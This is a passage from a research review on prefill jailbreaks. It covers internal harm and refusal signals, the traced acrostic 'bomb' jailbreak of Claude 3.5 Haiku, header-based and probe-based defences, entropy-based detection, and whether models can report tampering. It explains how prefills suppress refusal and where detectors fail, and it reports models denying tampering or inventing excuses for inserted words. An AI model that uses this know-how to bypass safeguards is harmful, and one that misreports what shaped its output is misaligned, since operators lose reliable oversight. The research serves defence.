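In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked harm and refusal readings token by token through a prefill. They built the readings from lists of words, such as "sorry" and "cannot" for refusal and "illegal" and "dangerous" for harm. To turn each list into directions in activation space, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in an intermediate activation affects the model's final output. They then rescaled the readings so that benign conversations averaged zero.

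Both readings weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal reading had fallen to the benign baseline, while the harm reading stayed above it and remained detectable as the model continued. The refusal reading during the answer was stronger in attacks that failed than in attacks that succeeded, so a detector based on refusal would do worst on the prefills that succeed.

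Chua's group, by contrast, found high refusal readings in the answers to some jailbreaks. The two studies used different attacks and built their directions differently. Chua's group also took each reading at its peak, whereas Yang and colleagues followed it across the prefill. A refusal reading may appear only briefly in a jailbroken answer.

The refusal reading might fade because the prefill suppresses an active safety process, or because ordinary continuation takes over. Kwon tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the prefill. Refusals rose by 21 percentage points, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. Kwon repeated the test on the base version, which has no safety training to suppress. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, and blocking attention elsewhere again made no difference. A prefill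 therefore seems to work mainly by making certain continuations likely, as any opening does, although Kwon found a small additional effect specific to the safety-trained model.

Recognised harm still has some influence on whether the model refuses. A weaker prefill left 41 prompts refused and 29 answered, and a refused prompt had a higher harm score than an answered one 63 to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. When Kwon added the harm direction to the first half of the answer, the model refused 42% of the prompts despite the full prefill. Adding it to the second half restored refusal for only 6%, even at double strength. These experiments used small models and few prompts, but they suggest that a prefilled model could still refuse for a short period, after which very little inside the model opposes continuing the answer.

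### A refusal at the end of a sentence

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, giving the clearest step-by-step record of two tendencies competing within one answer. The jailbreak used no prefill, but the problem was similar because the model began to comply before it recognised the request. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of a phrase, and asked the model to put the letters together and immediately say how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, gave one sentence of information, and then refused in a sentence beginning "However".

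The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from about 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced each token, then tested this explanation by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

Haiku wrote "BOMB" before it had recognised the request. Separate processes each produced a letter, and the model did not internally combine the letters into the idea of a bomb. Even after the word was written, two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak level on a direct request. The model represented the topic of bombs but had not connected it with the instruction to make one. Artificially activating a "make a bomb" feature at this point could make the model refuse immediately, while activating features for bombs in general never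 raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

The next words, "To make a bomb", came mostly from copying and grammar. They restated the request plainly, and the "making a bomb" features rose to roughly 80% of their level on a direct request. From here on, refusing competed with finishing the explanation, and there was about a 5% chance that the model would break off and refuse. A word later, about 30% of continuations backed out by turning to a vague phrase and declining to give details. Once the model had named the first ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the clause or sentence ended.

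At the full stop, features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to produce "However" and the refusal. This suggests that the tendency to refuse was present during the sentence but had little chance of changing the next word while the sentence's grammar required a different one. Consistent with this, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the prompt also forbade punctuation.

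The effect of switching off the new-sentence features depended on whether attention was held fixed. When it was, the word "However" mostly disappeared and the model refused directly. When attention could also change, the model kept complying. The sentence boundary therefore matters largely through attention, which the method does not explain.

This case comes closer to internal conflict than a high harm reading does. The researchers could see the model recognize harm, estimate the chance of refusal at successive points, and then watch the model refuse without outside help. But refusal was competing with the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence, and nothing in the record suggests a struggle against the attacker. The evidence also comes from a single prompt, and changing one word of it made an earlier refusal likely. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight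 for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Any-Depth Alignment

Haiku refused when it reached a new sentence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) artificially creates a similar opportunity to refuse by making the middle of an answer look like the start of a new one. It does this with the *assistant header*, the template tokens that mark the start of a chat model's turn. Safety training teaches models to refuse straight after this header, and Zhao's group found that activations at the last template token track whether a model will refuse.

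The method has two versions, which begin the same way. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far and adds the header to the end. In the first version, the model then adds up to 20 more tokens to the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. If not, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

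The second version generates no extra text. It passes the activation *h* at one header token to a linear probe, which calculates

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w* and *b* are numbers fixed in training. The software stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful. Zhang's group trained the probe to separate harmful continuations from harmless ones, with readings every 25 tokens up to token 500. On held-out texts, it was more than 99.5% accurate for models from several families. Probes on the last token the model had written consistently did worse.

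The researchers tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Most undefended models stopped refusing almost at once. Claude Sonnet 4, now retired, refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill without the defence, but over 95% with its first version, even after 500 tokens. The probe needs access to activations, so they could test it only on open models, where it stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers at every prefill length. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The middle column shows the range across four sets of harmful requests, and the last column shows how often a check wrongly flagged XSTest prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words.

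| Defence on Gemma 2 9B | Harmful answers stopped after a 500-token prefill | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1.3% | No check |
| Training on recovery examples, as in Qi's group | 47.0 to 61.3% | No check |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0 to 98.7%, and 99.2% on one set | 20.6% |
| Header and short continuation | 79.2 to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header and probe | 99.7 to 100% | 0.4% |

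The probe rarely flags harmless requests. On seven standard benchmarks for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, it flagged at most 1.8% of cases and usually almost none. It flagged only 0.4% of the XSTest prompts, but Gemma itself refused 14.0% of them, so users would see harmless requests refused more than 0.4% of the time. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

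The near-perfect results may partly reflect the probe learning one model's style, because the harmful texts in its training data and the harmful prefills in the test both came from a GPT model that the group had retrained to comply. Style can't fully explain the results, though, because the probe also worked when jailbreak prompts led Gemma to write its own harmful answers. There, it cut the average success rate of four attacks from over 50% to 2%.

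### An existing conflict or a new judgement?

Zhang and colleagues describe the safety judgement as already inside the model and unlocked by the header. This is clearly right in part, because the header contains no information about the answer, so whatever the probe detects there must come from the text and from activations the model has already computed. Yang's group could still detect the harm reading after a prefill, which is consistent with this.

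But a model can have information about harm without tending to refuse, and the group's measurements suggest that the tendency is mostly missing until the header is inserted. They tracked several features associated with refusal while Gemma 2 processed a harmful continuation. The features were almost inactive throughout the continuation and became strongly active only on the inserted header. This was one example, and the features came from a tool trained on the base version of Gemma, but the result agrees with the fading refusal signal in *J-Anchor* and with Kwon's evidence that a prefill works largely through ordinary continuation.

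After Zhang's group trained Gemma on harmful answers, which weakens its tendency to refuse, the probe still stopped about 90% of harmful prefills. The signal largely persisted even though refusal weakened, which is again better evidence that the model recognises the content than that it opposes it.

The header most likely leads the model to make a new judgement from information it already had, as if it were beginning a reply again with the harmful text in view. Haiku's refusal is different because the competing tendency appeared in the probabilities before anyone intervened, though we can't tell from one traced prompt how common that is.

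Zhang's group trained the probe to recognise harmful content rather than coercion. This distinction hardly matters to an operator who wants to stop a harmful answer, but it does matter to anyone who wants to use the probe to detect conflict.

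## Surprise at text the model did not write

A probe for harmful content can't detect that someone has prefilled a model's answer with a harmless sentence the model would not have written. But the model's predictions may have given the inserted words a low probability, which can be measured. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, published in May 2026, G. and Lindsey studied whether such predictions can distinguish a model's own text from text that someone else put in its turn. They worked largely on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model, and its base version.

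### Entropy and surprise

If *p(v)* is the probability that a model gives to token *v*, and *w* is the token that comes next, then output entropy *H* (the spread of the prediction) and surprise *S* are:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v), \qquad S = -\ln p(w)$$

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 97% and another 3%. The first has a surprise of 0.03 nats and the second 3.51, so the entropy is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 3.51, or about 0.13 nats. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 nats.

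The model picks the first token 97% of the time and the second 3% of the time, so the same sum gives the average surprise of the tokens it picks. When a model samples directly from its own predictions, its surprise therefore equals its entropy on average. On another writer's text, surprise tends to be higher than entropy. The difference, *S* − *H*, is the *excess surprise*.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

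G. and Lindsey found that chat models are usually more certain about the next token after reading their own text than after reading someone else's, although these definitions don't require it. They compared models' entropy on answers from different sources to 20 open-ended questions, such as what causes earthquakes and how to make a good cup of coffee. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. G. and Lindsey describe entropy on a model's own text as three to four times lower than on other text.

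The gap is absent in models near 2 billion parameters and reaches 0.1 to 0.4 nats near 70 billion. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely next tokens, so a gap of 0.1 nats means about 11% more options on other writers' text, and 0.4 nats means about 49% more. These are averages over many tokens, and the entropy at any single token is weak evidence of who wrote the text.

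The gap appears only after *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two common methods are enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. G. and Lindsey found this surprising because neither method trains the model on answers it is writing at the time. They suggest that post-training makes the model more confident during the assistant's turn, that its answers then contain more low-surprise tokens, and that these tokens lower its entropy further. They don't claim this explanation is complete.

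Post-training also makes models more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that the effective number of next tokens in Llama models was usually two to five times lower after post-training. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. This can't explain the gap by itself, because G. and Lindsey compared one model's responses to two kinds of text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much Olmo 3's answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of this variation in one version of the model and 38% in another, which had different training data. Normal entropy therefore differs between models, and a threshold that suits one may be wrong for another.

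### How surprise changes the next prediction

To find out whether surprise affects entropy, G. and Lindsey held the context fixed and changed a single token. They took the model's prediction, appended one token from it, and measured the entropy *H′* of the next prediction. They repeated this with 20 tokens for each context, from the most likely to much less likely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

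$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy, and the fraction on the right is the excess surprise relative to the entropy. The slope *a* was similar in three settings: the chat model starting an answer, the chat model reading web pages, and the base model reading web pages. The intercept *β* was close to zero for web pages but strongly negative for answers.

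For example, using invented values for *a* and *β*, if *a* is 0.2, the entropy is 0.5 nats and the next token has a surprise of 1 nat, then the relative excess surprise is 1. On a web page, with *β* at zero, entropy rises by 20% to 0.6 nats. In an answer, with *β* at −0.3, it falls by 10% to 0.45 nats. Entropy in a chat model's answer therefore tends to fall unless a token is surprising enough to offset the decline.

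The line alone doesn't show that the model uses an internal measure of surprise. G. and Lindsey looked for one by grouping activations by the surprise of the latest token and averaging each group. They then pushed the model's activations towards one group's average at a time, in the first half of its layers. Output entropy rose when they pushed towards high-surprise averages and fell when they pushed towards low-surprise ones, so the representation has a causal effect.

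The same test on a representation of entropy, which the model also carries, gave a very different result. The target values covered a range of 0.93 nats, but actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web pages. A probe could read this representation accurately even though changing it has almost no effect.

The surprise representation explains only part of the entropy gap, and how it changes the prediction is unknown. The representation also differs between settings. When the chat model was reading web pages, its directions for seven of eight entropy and surprise measures resembled the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. When it was writing answers, all eight similarities were negative. A surprise probe trained on web pages might therefore fail on the text it is meant to check. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can avoid this problem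 by calculating surprise directly.

### A topic chosen before the answer begins

Surprise is a property of individual tokens, but a prefill can also depart from the topic the model was about to discuss. To test this, G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named one, such as haggis. The remaining seven pairs covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

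G. and Lindsey first collected 50 answers to each open prompt from the chat model and from its base version. In every category, the chat model's most common topic made up a larger share of its answers, and it used fewer topics overall. They conclude that the chat model settles on a topic before it produces its first token.

They then prefilled answers with a few words that the chat model had written in response to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is". They placed these words after either the specific prompt or the open one, which the model would probably have answered with another food. In all eight categories, the chat model's average entropy over tokens 6 to 300 was higher after the open prompt. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the heading, the figure and the abstract agree on the direction given here.) The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming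 a food narrows an otherwise wide choice.

Of the paper's experiments, this one comes closest to testing for conflict rather than authorship. The same model wrote the inserted words in both conditions, and haggis is a harmless topic, yet entropy rose when the words didn't fit what the model was going to write. But the rise may come from the phrasing rather than the topic. A model asked to think of a food tends to begin with something like "The food I've chosen is", so "Haggis is" would be an odd opening whatever food the model was going to name. A better comparison would keep the open prompt and the usual opening, and change only whether the prefill names the food the model names most often or another one.

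The repeated answers also don't show that the model stores its choice in advance. If it gives high probabilities to the first few tokens of "pizza", it will write about pizza most of the time without any separate plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that decoding a future word from activations doesn't establish planning, because the decoded information may not affect what the model writes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found such cases in models as large as Llama-3 70B. At a line break, these models carried information compatible with a plan, but they relied on an earlier word when generating text. Evidence for a stored choice therefore has to come from changing the stored information and checking whether the output changes.

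### How the model reports a prefill

G. and Lindsey did change it in an experiment on explicit recognition. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

Attention stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information from it. The researchers replaced the keys and values stored for the user's prompt with those from the other prompt in the pair and left the words of the answer unchanged.

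In one direction, the researchers caused false alarms. The model answered the open prompt freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then substituted the stored vectors from the haggis prompt, so the information at the user's tokens no longer matched the food in the answer. The model's verdict changed to "prefilled" in all eight categories for at least one choice of when to begin the substitution.

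In the other direction, they suppressed correct detections in the five categories where the model reliably detected prefills of 4 to 15 tokens. The model had given the "prefilled" verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in these categories. After they substituted vectors that matched the prefilled topic, the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

The substitution worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began analysing that answer. The model must therefore make the comparison when it judges the answer, using the stored information from the prompt and the answer's text, rather than simply retrieving a judgement it formed while writing.

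G. and Lindsey call the stored information the model's intent, but their experiment doesn't fully separate intent from the request. Substituting the haggis vectors also changes the information about the user's question that is available to later tokens. If the question now appears to ask for a description of haggis and the answer is about pizza, the two don't match, whether or not the model chose a food. The correct detections are better evidence for intent, since an answer about haggis is an acceptable response to "Think of a food", but the model might have detected the prefill from its odd opening. Isolating intent would require changing the stored topic without changing the request.

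The evidence is stronger that explicit detection is separate from the entropy effect. The researchers measured how the substitution changed the output of attention and split this change into two parts, one along the model's representations of entropy and surprise and one perpendicular to them. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. The model can therefore respond to inserted text through surprise without reporting it, and can report a prefill without using its representation of surprise.

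*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) reports a similar split in a much larger set of models. While each of 19 open models was writing an answer, software replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". In all 19, entropy over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.16 to 0.92 nats higher than the average for an undisturbed answer. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. In some replies, they apologised for a typo or claimed the odd word was a joke.

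Those models had no instruction to look for tampering, so their failure to mention it doesn't show that they couldn't detect it. Entropy may also have risen mainly because replacing "the" with "scarf" breaks the grammar of any sentence, whoever wrote it. Cetoli's smallest models, with roughly 2 billion parameters, also reacted, although G. and Lindsey found no gap at that size between a model's own text and other text.

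A model's explicit judgement of whether it wrote a text can even go against how predictable it finds the text. In a companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. It put the probability that it had written its own summaries of news articles at 0.85 to 0.88, but gave only 0.05 for summaries it had written while playing a pirate. Across 22 such characters, it was less likely to claim a text when its entropy on that text was much higher than the character's own. Well-known passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, were an exception. The model almost never claimed to have written these, although its entropy on them was very low because it had memorised them.

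*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes identify concepts that researchers inject into their activations, so explicit recognition also extends beyond inserted text. But it is far from reliable. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B denied tampering 83.4% of the time when asked about adversarial prefills.

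### Surprise as a detector

The main advantage of surprise as a signal is that it responds to coercion even when the text is harmless. In the two-by-two test, a prefill about haggis belongs in the coerced harmless cell, where a content classifier should give the same low reading as for any other text about food. G. and Lindsey's measurements of surprise rise in that cell. They did not test harmful text, so there are no results for the two harmful cells.

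Surprise is unlikely to help detect jailbreak prompts that don't insert text into the model's turn. In these attacks, the model writes the harmful answer itself, choosing tokens that it rates as likely given the prompt, even though it would not have produced the answer if asked plainly.

Even for prefills, it is often not useful to know that the model did not write the text. A company that accepts a prefill already knows which words the customer supplied, and many prefills are innocent. Surprise could be more useful when a customer sends back an edited conversation and the company has kept no record of the original. In other cases, it is more useful to know whether the prefill departs from what the model was going to write, and the evidence on that comes mainly from eight pairs of simple prompts.

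Entropy also rises for reasons unrelated to coercion. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REWIND*, collected 20 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 mathematics problems. Average entropy was 0.177 nats for correct answers and 0.371 for incorrect ones. This difference of 0.19 nats is within the range that G. and Lindsey found between text that large models had written and text they had not, even though the model wrote all of these answers itself. A detector with an entropy threshold between the two averages would therefore flag many errors that did not result from coercion.

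Token entropy is less related to a problem's difficulty than to whether the answer is going wrong. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the share of other models that failed a problem. Its correlation with average token entropy was only 0.24 and 0.26 on two sets of mathematics problems. For problems the model had solved, the average correlation fell to 0.14.

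Excess surprise, *S* − *H*, should avoid much of this confusion. On a hard problem, a model's entropy *H* and the surprise *S* of its own tokens rise together, so the difference still averages about zero. A detector could average *S* − *H* over the suspicious passage instead of looking for high entropy afterwards. An attacker could still defeat it with a prefill to which the model assigns high probability, such as a memorised passage or words the model wrote in response to another prompt. G. and Lindsey used prefills of the second kind.

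Some forms of coercion lower entropy. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden responses planted during training, and instructions that an attacker slips into the prompt. Both attacks force the model to produce a fixed string. While the model wrote the string, entropy was unusually steady and mostly below 0.01, so a detector that looks only for high entropy would miss these attacks. DualSentinel instead looks for a steady stretch of low entropy. Because ordinary factual answers can also have low entropy, it then adds an instruction that changes the task, and raises an alarm only if the low stretch appears again.

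False alarms are also likely in *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools and read the results. When Yang, Li and Holtzman gave models a message reporting that an event had upset part of their plan, the number of plausible next tokens rose, though less in heavily post-trained models. Such a message is unexpected but doesn't coerce the model. G. and Lindsey did not test agents and say they do not know how the effect behaves when a model's own text alternates with tool results.

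They suggest that a model's sensitivity to prefills could form the basis of a defence against prefill attacks, but they did not build or test one. Yang and colleagues did test a defence, J-Anchor, which uses harm and refusal readings instead of surprise. It takes both readings at the start of the model's turn, before the prefill, and does nothing unless they suggest a risky request. If they do, it sets a target for each refusal direction:

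$$z^{*} = \rho \cdot \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\ z_{\text{harm}})$$

Each *z* is a reading measured in standard deviations from the benign average, and *ρ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose *ρ* is 1, the initial refusal reading is 2 and the harm reading is 3. The target is then 3. If the refusal reading has fallen to 0.5 partway through the prefill, the software adds the missing 2.5. On four open models, the method substantially reduced attack success and largely preserved the models' behaviour on benign requests.

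Like explicit prefill detection, J-Anchor compares information from before the answer with what follows, but it compares only harm and refusal. A question about video games should not trigger the defence, so a prefill that praises blockbuster games to a model that prefers indie games should pass through unchanged.

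## Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Harm readings and surprise require access to a model's activations or output probabilities, but anyone who can chat with a model can ask whether it meant what it just wrote. The answer is evidence of conflict only if it depends on what the model was going to say, not just on how the text looks afterwards.

### Disowning an out-of-place word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey asked nine Claude models whether they had meant what they said. Each model read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and had to give the word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

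A model could produce this reply in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out again what it would have said, and find that "bread" doesn't fit. Or it could compare "bread" with the prediction it had already computed while reading the sentence, which Lindsey calls its prior intention.

Lindsey tested whether earlier activations matter by changing them without changing the text. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then added this vector at the tokens of the sentence before the prefill, so that the model's activations already represented bread before the prefill. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

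The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and two controls. In one, Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word, to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the activations in general. In the other, Lindsey added the matching vector after the prefill, at the follow-up question, and found no similar effect, so the idea of bread had to be present before the word appeared.

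Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in disowned words, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared models at the layer and strength that worked best for each, and choosing the best of many noisy results can make a weak effect look stronger than it is.

Lindsey suggests that an attention head could compare the word that appeared with the word the model had predicted. Different parts of the head would represent the two words, and the head would respond when they match. This would be close to a true conflict check, since it compares the output with the model's own plan and works on harmless text.

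The evidence doesn't quite establish that, because adding "bread" to the sentence's activations may change what the sentence brings to mind. A model that ignored its earlier prediction and worked out the answer again would then also arrive at "bread". Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with something new. G. and Lindsey had the same problem when they replaced the stored information about a prompt, since that changed the apparent request along with any stored intent.

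### Noticing an injected concept without naming it

Lindsey also told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half the trials, then asked it directly whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one.

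This task worked best with injections about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers, while the prefill effect was strongest slightly past the middle. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

A model can also detect an injection without identifying the injected concept, as Lederman and Mahowald (2026) show in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept was injected.

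When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen still reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that the model detects early on that something is unusual, and that continuing the injection later makes it more likely to produce the right word.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, a group of features produces the answer "No". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress this group, so the model can answer "Yes". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

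Researchers disagree about how far these reports reflect a model's knowledge of its own state. In 29% of Lederman and Mahowald's trials with one of the stronger injections, Qwen also said that it felt as though it had hands, so some of its positive answers come from a bias towards "yes". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that three open models couldn't reliably tell an altered activation from an altered prompt, so the models may only be detecting that something is odd.

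Replication results also conflict. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model that Lederman and Mahowald used. Another, *Introspection or entropy?*, compared how much injections changed answers to the detection question with how much they changed answers to unrelated factual questions. The average difference across a range of open models was almost zero, although individual models showed large differences in both directions.

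### Harmful prefills and the recognition gap

A randomly chosen word is easy to disown, and nobody is harmed if the model accepts it. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put the same question to models after harmful prefills in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. (Wang and colleagues studied prefill awareness in commercial models.)

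The researchers used 1,085 harmful requests from four standard test sets. Each model answered every request twice, once without a prefill and once with one that started a compliant answer. For two of the test sets, they searched for an effective prefill for each request and model. For the other two, nearly all the prefills were "Sure, here is".

After each answer, the researchers asked the model one of two follow-up questions. The intention question used Lindsey's exact wording, and the tampering question was "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The models could reply freely, and a classifier sorted the replies into those that claimed the answer as the model's own and those that rejected it. A reply that denied tampering counted as claiming the answer.

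A model that disowns everything would disown every prefilled answer, so the rate on prefilled answers means little by itself. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define the *recognition gap*:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefill})$$

The main results cover only the requests where the prefill changed whether the model answered safely, according to a separate safety classifier. For Qwen3-14B, there were 456 of these. It claimed to have meant 86.8% of its free answers and 12.7% of its prefilled answers. This gap of 74.1 percentage points was the largest of any model. Over all 1,085 requests, the rates were 83.9% and 42.1%, a gap of 41.8 points.

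| Model | Requests where the prefill changed safety | Free answers claimed | Prefilled answers claimed | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 454 | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 437 | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 492 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 422 | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 384 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 456 | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
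| Qwen3 32B | 119 | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 293 | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 400 | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 293 | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled answers and only 48% of the answers they had written freely, so disowning an answer doesn't show that a model recognised it as prefilled. An operator who treated every disowned answer as a sign of coercion would catch about 75% of these prefills but wrongly flag about 52% of the free answers. Llama 3.2 3B disowned 93% of its prefilled answers and 86% of its free ones.

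Larger models weren't consistently better. The gap peaked at 8 billion parameters for Llama and 14 billion for Qwen, and it kept rising with size only in the Gemma family.

The replies are also hard to classify. The classifier counted one Llama reply as a rejection, though the reply said only that the model couldn't provide information on illegal or harmful activities and didn't mention whether it had meant the earlier text. It counted a similar reply from Qwen3-4B, that the model does not create inappropriate content, as a claim. The classifier agreed fairly well with human annotators overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it partly measured whether the model refused again.

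Among 6,767 rejections, Llama models most often cited a policy, and Gemma models most often blamed a failure of their safety protocols. Qwen models usually said they hadn't intended the answer, without giving a more specific reason. These explanations also suggested to Nguyen and colleagues that the models might be reacting to harmful content through the same mechanism that produces refusals, though such explanations may be invented, as the ones about bread were.

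### Removing the refusal direction

To test this, the researchers removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They edited every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

Here *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The edit subtracts the part of each matrix's output that lies along *r*, so the model can no longer write in that direction. As a control, they made the same edit with ten random directions in five of the models. The table shows the recognition gap over all requests.

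| Model | Original gap (points) | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed: mean and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 (6.0 to 15.8) |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 (3.8 to 7.3) |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 (−4.4 to −1.8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 (14.7 to 19.9) |

Removing the refusal direction brought the gap close to zero in all five models. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, already had almost no gap over the full set, but its gap on the smaller set of requests also closed.

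Tests with random directions make this result less impressive. In Qwen3-14B, where the gap was largest, removing a random direction closed it as completely as removing the refusal direction. Removing random directions also closed more than half of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, though removing the refusal direction closed more. The edits barely affected scores on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't simply broken the models. The recognition gap seems fragile, and closing it clearly depended on the refusal direction only in Gemma 3 27B.

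Another problem with the causal test is that removing the refusal direction makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests even without a prefill. Its free and prefilled answers become more alike, and a prefilled answer may no longer be coerced, since the model might have given it anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prefilled answers that the model claimed rose from 28.6% to 60.6%, the same as its rate for free answers. The model may have lost the ability to recognise a prefill, or there may no longer have been much difference to recognise. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the original model write the answers and using the edited model only for the follow-up question.

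The same kind of edit had the opposite effect on injected concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, the share of injections it reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so removing this habit makes them more likely to report them. Disowning a harmful answer, by contrast, may itself be a form of refusal, in which case removing refusal would make a model less likely to disown a prefill. We therefore can't infer much about one kind of self-report from a model's success on the other.

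### A harmless prefill as a control

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models disown a prefilled answer because it is harmful or because they would not have written it. They used a harmless prefill of the same length as the harmful one. The harmless text came from the model's own answers to general knowledge questions, on subjects such as photosynthesis or the printing press. The user's request was still harmful, so this prefill was off topic.

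If harmful content causes the gap, it should disappear with the harmless prefill, but it should remain if the model recognises that the text isn't what it was going to write. The researchers tested five models, and the table gives the share of answers each one claimed.

| Model | No prefill | Harmless prefill | Harmful prefill | Gap with harmless prefill (points) | Gap with harmful prefill (points) |
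|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 41.6% | 28.5% | 14.6 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.7% | 63.6% | 40.6% | −0.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.9% | 84.1% | 42.1% | −0.3 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.5% | 21.0% | 27.4% | 16.5 | 10.1 |
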